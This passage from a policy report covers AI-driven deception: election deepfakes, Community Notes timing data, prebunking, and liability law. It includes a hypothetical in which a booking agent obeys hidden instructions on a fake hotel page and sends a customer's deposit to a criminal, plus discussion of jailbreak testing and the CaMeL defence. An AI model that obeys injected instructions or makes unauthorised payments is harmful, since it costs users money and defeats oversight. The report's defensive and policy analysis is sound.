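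Later that year, the director of national intelligence reduced the Foreign Malign Influence Center and moved its functions elsewhere. The Alliance for Securing Democracy called the center the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign interference. By April 2026, the Justice Department had also closed its election command post and restricted state officials' access to threat briefings, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Cutting Back on State Election Safeguards* (2026).

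DiMolfetta (2026), in *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*, reported in September that the federal cybersecurity agency was again offering support to election officials before the midterms. Arizona planned to accept it on Election Day, but some officials said it came too late to help them prepare, and staffing cuts had already weakened working relationships. In October, sources said cooperation was weakening with industry as well as with the states (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*). Companies can still ban accounts, but they have fewer people to ask who was behind those accounts.

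### Who pays for a deceived agent

Suppose a travel agency uses an AI agent to book hotels. The agency is the deployer, and the company that sells the agent is the provider. A criminal puts up a fake hotel page with hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and sends the criminal a customer's $3,000 deposit. The customer had ticked a box allowing the agent to make bookings without further approval.

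The criminal owes the money but will probably never be found. The customer's best claim is against the agency, which took the deposit and promised a hotel room. The agency could say that the customer had waived approval, but few customers would understand that as accepting the risk of hidden instructions. A Canadian tribunal dealt with a simpler case in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

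The agency can then try to recover the money from the provider, but the standard terms will probably limit the provider's liability, often to roughly what the customer has paid for the service. The provider may also have warned its customers to require human approval for payments. If the agency ignored that advice, it will probably bear most of the loss.

Without the agency, the user is in a much worse position. Someone who gives a personal agent access to a bank account has only the provider to claim against, under terms the provider wrote. Payment law may help. In the US, a consumer owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card, but it's unclear whether a payment is unauthorised if the cardholder's own agent made it.

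The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation for damage caused by defective software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. A company can't reduce its liability to the victim by blaming a hacker who exploited the defect. It can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be weak for prompt injection, which is well known even though nobody can fully prevent it.

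The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses. A family might therefore have a claim if an injected instruction made an agent delete their photographs, but they would have to rely on other law if it made the agent transfer their savings to someone else. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

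### The case for leaving it to existing law

Some lawyers and companies think existing law is enough. Negligence law requires companies to take reasonable care, and what counts as reasonable can change as defences improve. A statute that prescribed today's defences might require the wrong ones in two years. Negligence law also has no computing threshold, so it applies to a small company's badly designed agent as well as to a frontier model. Businesses can divide the risk by contract and insure against it. If an attack exposes personal data, European data protection law already requires appropriate security and provides for fines.

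This argument is fairly convincing for agents that cause large, provable losses to businesses with lawyers. It is weaker for a consumer who has lost $300, because suing would cost more than the loss and the provider holds most of the records that would show what went wrong.

Accountability is weakest when a model gives false answers. Talarico could sue the company for defamation, but he would have to meet the demanding standard that applies to politicians. In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host, Mark Walters, to embezzlement. The court ruled this way partly because OpenAI warned users that the chatbot makes mistakes and the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. A company that kept repeating an accusation after someone had shown it was false would have a harder time in court. A voter who changed their vote because they believed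 a false answer would have no claim.

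## What would it take to contain these risks?

Containing these risks would take faster action on the platforms where fakes spread, tighter limits on AI agents, and a second check before anyone acts on an important message. Better safeguards in commercial tools would also help, but they can't stop someone who runs an open-weight model. Researchers have tested only a few of the proposals outside the laboratory. The best tested is Community Notes, X's system of corrections written by users. A note greatly reduces the sharing of a false post but usually appears after most of the sharing has happened.

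### Test the tools before people can use them

Legislators could require AI companies to let outsiders test image, video and voice tools on deceptive requests before each release. Companies now mostly choose their own tests, so the results are hard to compare. OpenAI and NewsGuard, for example, got very different results for OpenAI's image tools, largely because they counted different things as failures. Using the same prompts and the same definition of failure would make the results comparable.

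Testing is cheap by the industry's standards. The July comparison of four leading models implies that 1,000 random jailbreak attempts cost about $14,000 on each of the two strongest. Testing video would cost more because people have to watch the results, but delayed releases would be the larger expense.

If a government set a pass mark for image tools, it would be deciding which political images they may produce, and the officials who set it might well appear in those images. Requiring companies to publish their failure rates instead would avoid most of that problem, but a company with a high rate could choose not to improve.

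Ahmed wants companies to treat election content as a sensitive category and to enforce each policy on every version of a product. OpenAI did the second within months, closing the gap between ChatGPT's fast and slow versions. It had already written the rule, so it probably only had to add some checking to a product that people choose for its speed.

Outside testing also depends on companies allowing it, because researchers have to ask models for prohibited content, which often breaks the terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. Criticising a technology company carries legal risk. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on hate speech, and the group had to defend itself until a judge dismissed the case the next year.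 A promise of protection could shelter attackers who call themselves researchers, so it should probably cover only people who report what they find and don't publish working attacks.

### Make important actions need a second check

Businesses that use AI agents can limit what a deceived agent is able to do. In tests, the strict CaMeL design stopped agents from completing about one in twelve of the tasks they would otherwise have completed. Companies could accept that loss for agents that handle money and leave the design out of agents that only sort newsletters.

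People need similar protection. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Decision-Security Problem*, Muhammad Irfan argues that governments concentrate on the fake and neglect what an organisation does after receiving it. He wants organisations to rehearse attacks before they use AI in risky work. Organisers might play staff a cloned voice of a senior official, or insert a false summary into the software that advises them. They would then check whether people and AI tools still agreed on what was happening, who was in charge and what that person had authorised.

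This is an opinion article and reports no trial, but the Arup fraud supports the idea. If a firm makes 2,000 large transfers a year and spends ten minutes confirming each by phone, the rule takes about 333 hours of staff time, which would cost far less than Arup lost. The rule suits emergencies less well, because a ten-minute delay that hardly matters for an invoice may matter a great deal for an evacuation order.

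Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks AI companies are responsible for making their chatbots tell users when information is limited or thinly sourced. Google or Microsoft could do this by checking how old a claim is and how many established outlets have reported it. But a warning still repeats the accusation, and Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments suggest that warnings only partly work. When a serious accusation comes from an unknown account, a chatbot would therefore do better to say that it has found no reliable reporting and leave out the details, even if that sometimes delays a true story.

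### Preserve the evidence that a recording is real

Platforms could stop stripping provenance records from uploads, and other governments could copy California's rule requiring large platforms to read and display them. Some platforms already read the records, so the engineering is not especially difficult. Privacy is a more serious concern, because a record of when and on what device someone filmed a police officer could help the police find that person. Platforms would have to let people remove such details without losing the rest of the record.

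Camera makers can help by building devices that sign genuine footage when someone takes it, as Google's Pixel 10 Pro already does. News agencies, courts and election offices would probably benefit most. It would take many years for most of the world's phones to sign their pictures, and if people forgot that genuine pictures can be unsigned, a witness with an old phone would be easier to dismiss.

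Irfan suggests that organisations slow down and verify when a file's provenance is missing or inconsistent. That makes sense for a bank that receives documents from a few known partners, but a social media platform that did the same would slow down almost everything.

DiResta (2026) writes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that short-handed election officials struggle to get attention for their corrections. A platform could give each verified election office a staffed contact and display its correction beside a false claim about where or when to vote. This would require a few people on duty during voting. Some people, especially American conservatives, worry that officials would use the channel to suppress criticism. Limiting it to checkable facts about voting procedure, and publishing every request afterwards, would reduce that risk. The limit would also mean that the channel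 couldn't help a candidate like Talarico.

### What two hours are worth

Suppose a fake gains views at a steady rate and would reach 850,000 in 24 hours, roughly what the Talarico video got in its first day. If the platform stopped it after two hours, at about 71,000 views (850,000 × 2/24), it would prevent 92% of that total.

Real posts don't spread evenly. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) followed misleading posts for 36 hours and found that those with notes took only 6.25 hours on average to collect half of their reposts. The last column below is calculated as if views follow a similar pattern, with views per hour halving every 6.25 hours.

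| Platform stops the fake after | Views so far, even spread | Views so far, early surge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 71,000 | 182,000 |
| 6 hours | 213,000 | 444,000 |
| 12 hours | 425,000 | 672,000 |
| 18.1 hours | 641,000 | 791,000 |

In Chuai and colleagues' data, a note appeared a median of 18.1 hours after the post. A platform that acted that late would prevent only about 7% of the views in the last column.

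Some fakes get almost no views until a famous account shares them. Stopping such a fake two hours after it was posted would prevent nearly all the harm, but the platform would have little reason to look at it that early.

Acting early also means acting with less information. In its first few hours, a genuine leak can look just like a fabricated one, since both may come from an unfamiliar source and draw a denial from the person they accuse. In October 2020, Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about emails from Hunter Biden's laptop, and Facebook limited the story's reach while it waited for fact-checkers. Twitter reversed its decision within days, and journalists later authenticated thousands of the emails.

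### Slowing a post without judging it

Friction avoids some of this difficulty because the platform doesn't have to decide what is true. The platform can ask people to confirm before they share a fast-spreading video that nobody has verified, or stop recommending the video for an hour while someone checks it. In April 2020, WhatsApp stopped people from sending a much-forwarded message to more than one chat at a time, and reported that such messages fell by 70%.

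Gentler prompts may work too. *AI-driven disinformation*, by Romanishyn, Malytska and Goncharuk, cites experiments in which people shared fewer false headlines after a reminder to think about accuracy. The reminder's effect depends on people caring whether a post is true, so it won't affect a propagandist.

Adding friction reduces the activity that platforms sell to advertisers. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, estimated this reduction with a simulation based on Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. Accuracy prompts and a chronological feed both reduced retweeting modestly. The chronological feed also made people's attention more varied and audiences less separate, while the prompts left audiences as separate as before. The simulation covered politicians and news outlets in general and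 didn't measure falsehoods, so it is better evidence about how these changes affect activity than about how they affect deepfakes.

Friction also delays true posts, including footage of a disaster that people nearby urgently need. A platform could reduce this harm by choosing its targets more carefully, for example by slowing posts that start to accumulate comments correcting them. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) examined 1,841 misleading posts that later received notes. The first correcting comment typically appeared after about six minutes, and a note after 9.7 hours. Organised supporters of a politician would soon learn to write "fake" under genuine recordings, so the comments should prompt a human check rather than an automatic penalty.

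### What Community Notes have achieved

On X, volunteers propose notes and other volunteers rate them. The software displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This makes it hard for one political side to take over the system.

Chuai and colleagues compared posts that received notes with similar ones that didn't. Once a note appeared, reposts fell by an average of 61.2%. But so much of the sharing had already happened that notes reduced the total by only 14.9%. The researchers estimate that the reduction would have been 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after the post. Notes that appeared after 24 hours made no significant difference to the total.

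*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) used a different statistical method on posts from 2023 and reached similar figures, with reposts down 46.1% after a note and 11.6% overall. Views fell much less, by 13.5% after a note and 5.5% overall, so X continued to show people the posts even as they reposted them less.

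In the timing example, if a note appears on the fake after two hours, when it has 182,000 views, and reduces later views by 13.5%, the fake still finishes the day with about 760,000 views. The note slows its spread but doesn't stop it. The actual total would probably be lower, because early notes have larger effects. Later viewers would also at least see the correction.

Chuai and colleagues found that notes worked less well on posts with pictures or video, while Slaughter and colleagues found larger reductions on such posts, including those that note writers had criticised as altered media. Chuai and colleagues also found weaker effects on political posts and on posts from accounts with many followers, so notes may be less effective during elections.

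Most false posts never get a note. The review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that on 91% of posts with proposed notes, none ever earned a "helpful" rating. Before the midterms, NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false election claims it checked on X, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). The agreement rule that protects the system from partisans may be partly responsible. ISD calls this a paradox of consensus, since opposing raters are least likely to agree on the most divisive claims.

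People whose posts are corrected by notes don't seem to post less misleading material later, either. The University of Rochester describes a study of 264,600 posts in which authors were 32% more likely to delete a post if its note was public. But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no significant overall change in what users posted afterwards. The quarter of users with the most misleading records posted slightly more misleading material.

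### Can AI make corrections faster?

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose Community Notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that their own AI writer now produces 52% of the notes that X displays. When it and another writer both propose notes on a post, it is first 60% of the time. No human proposed a note on 42% of the posts with a displayed note, so AI does seem to reach falsehoods that volunteers miss.

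AI-written Community Notes are also fairly good. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker tested their own AI writer on X for three months. People with different political views rated its notes higher than human notes on the same posts. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, found that X displayed 15.8% of AI notes on political topics, compared with 5.7% of human ones.

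Writing is only part of the delay, though. In the R Street Institute's data, notes that got a verdict took a median of 6.0 hours if AI wrote them and 6.3 hours if a person did, because volunteers still had to rate them. Showing urgent notes to more raters at once might save more time than writing them faster. AI notes do use volunteers' attention better, with 304 ratings for each displayed note, compared with 908 for human notes.

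A few operators now have a lot of influence over which falsehoods get a correction. DiResta, who is building an AI note writer herself, points out that X runs the six dominant ones and that X's owner often promotes election conspiracy theories. Indicator similarly complains that a handful of bots are replacing the community. Human raters limit the danger because they still decide which notes X displays, but they can only choose from the notes that are proposed.

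Meta's experience may be better evidence on whether volunteers can replace professional fact-checkers. The midterms were the first national vote since Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and introduced its own Community Notes. Mantzarlis (2026) reviewed the result in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* and concluded that volunteers behave differently from professionals. The R Street Institute found that AI note writers often cite Reuters, Snopes and PolitiFact, so cutting professional fact-checking would eventually weaken automated fact-checking too.

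### Preparing people in advance

Prebunking teaches people about a manipulation technique before they meet it, often with a short video. It doesn't require anyone to find the fake first, so it could in principle help in the hours before a correction exists.

Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, tested videos from a campaign that had reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections. Google helped make the videos and employs some of the researchers. The team surveyed almost 20,000 people aged 45 and over. Some watched a video about a tactic such as scapegoating, while the control group watched highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. The videos about tactics made people better at recognising manipulation, by between 0.08 and 0.38 standard deviations, so the average person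 who watched one did better than roughly 53% to 65% of the control group.

It is less clear that such videos change what people do. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, ran advertisements on Twitter aimed at 967,640 users and found no meaningful change in what they posted. Only about 7.5% of those users probably saw an advertisement, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The campaigns were cheap, costing $15,563, or about 11 cents per video view.

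The lesson also fades. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite earlier research in which the effect of this video wore off within 48 hours. But *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a statement from the American Psychological Association, cites effects that lasted at least a week, and three months or more with brief reminders. A campaign would need to repeat its videos close to the vote.

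Critics worry that prebunking makes people doubt everything. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) raises this concern about Sudan, where more suspicion of AI could make genuine recordings easier to dismiss. But in an American experiment from July 2026, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) found that people briefed on common misinformation strategies judged claims better without becoming more cynical. However, 15% of the people assigned to those briefings dropped out, mostly while reading them, compared with 8% in the other groups. People scrolling through a feed would presumably be even less likely to finish them.

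### After the damage is done

Regulators could require companies to report serious cases of manipulation, including those that cause no breakdown. Irfan notes that a system can keep running normally while it acts on a false premise. In the fake hotel page example, the logs might show an ordinary booking. Current reporting rules mostly concern catastrophes, so other companies may never hear of the trick. Reporting takes staff time, and the companies that look hardest for manipulation will seem to have the most problems. Aviation regulators encourage reporting by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially, with some protection from penalties, and AI regulators could do the same for companies.

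AI companies and platforms could also share what they know about who is behind an operation, since each has only part of the evidence. Outside researchers such as Graphika, which linked the Talarico video to Storm-1516, can add what they have learned about a group's habits from earlier campaigns. Sharing account data threatens users' privacy, and many Republicans distrust any government role in this work, so an independent body with published rules would probably last longer than a government unit.

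Victims need a remedy that doesn't require them to search the internet for every copy. StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, lets an adult create a digital fingerprint of an intimate image without the image leaving their device. Participating platforms then look for matches. Governments could require more platforms to take part. A heavily edited copy may still get through, and a fingerprint doesn't help someone who has already lost a job or a friend. Compensation would help with those losses if the victim can find someone to sue.

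Payment services, app stores and web hosts are easier to find than the people who run nudify sites. David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, told Indicator that he hopes a California law, AB 621, will hold the "tech infrastructure" around those sites accountable, as well as their operators. A site that can't take card payments has little reason to operate. But payment companies tend to remove more than they have to. In July 2025, under pressure from its payment processors, the games shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including lawful ones. Getting a court order against a named site would take longer than asking a card company to act, but it would be much fairer.

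### Tools, distribution or verification

These proposals amount to three strategies, which hold up very differently when the attacker uses a downloaded model or works from abroad.

| Strategy | Against open-weight models | Against foreign actors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control the tools | Hardly works after release | Works while they use commercial tools | Refused satire, news and research |
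| Control distribution | Works, because the fake still needs an audience | Works where the platform cooperates | True posts slowed or removed |
| Strengthen verification and resilience | Works | Works | Time, training and constant repetition |

Controlling commercial AI tools is useful even against foreign actors, because convenience matters to professionals too. The Iranian operatives used ChatGPT, although they could have downloaded a model, and OpenAI caught them. Strict controls would push some professionals towards open-weight models, where no company can monitor them, but would also stop many casual users who won't take the trouble to switch.

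A platform can restrict a deepfake's distribution regardless of how it was made or where its maker lives. X could remove the Talarico video without knowing who had produced it. The weakness is that the platform may be unwilling to act. Regulators can put pressure on an unwilling company, but rarely within two hours, and nobody can moderate encrypted messages in the same way.

Verification works whatever the source of the deception, but Gazis and colleagues note that generating a fake costs less than authenticating a recording thoroughly. Institutions can't check everything, so they have to reserve verification for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm. Verification is therefore the best defence against fraud, because a company knows in advance which payments matter. It is a weaker defence in an election, because a campaign can't make voters phone a known number to check a claim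 before they believe it.

Verification does little for the victim of a sexual deepfake, so the tool has to block the image from being made or the platform has to take it down. Neither measure helps much against a hijacked agent, and narrowly limiting the agent's permissions remains the most reliable protection.
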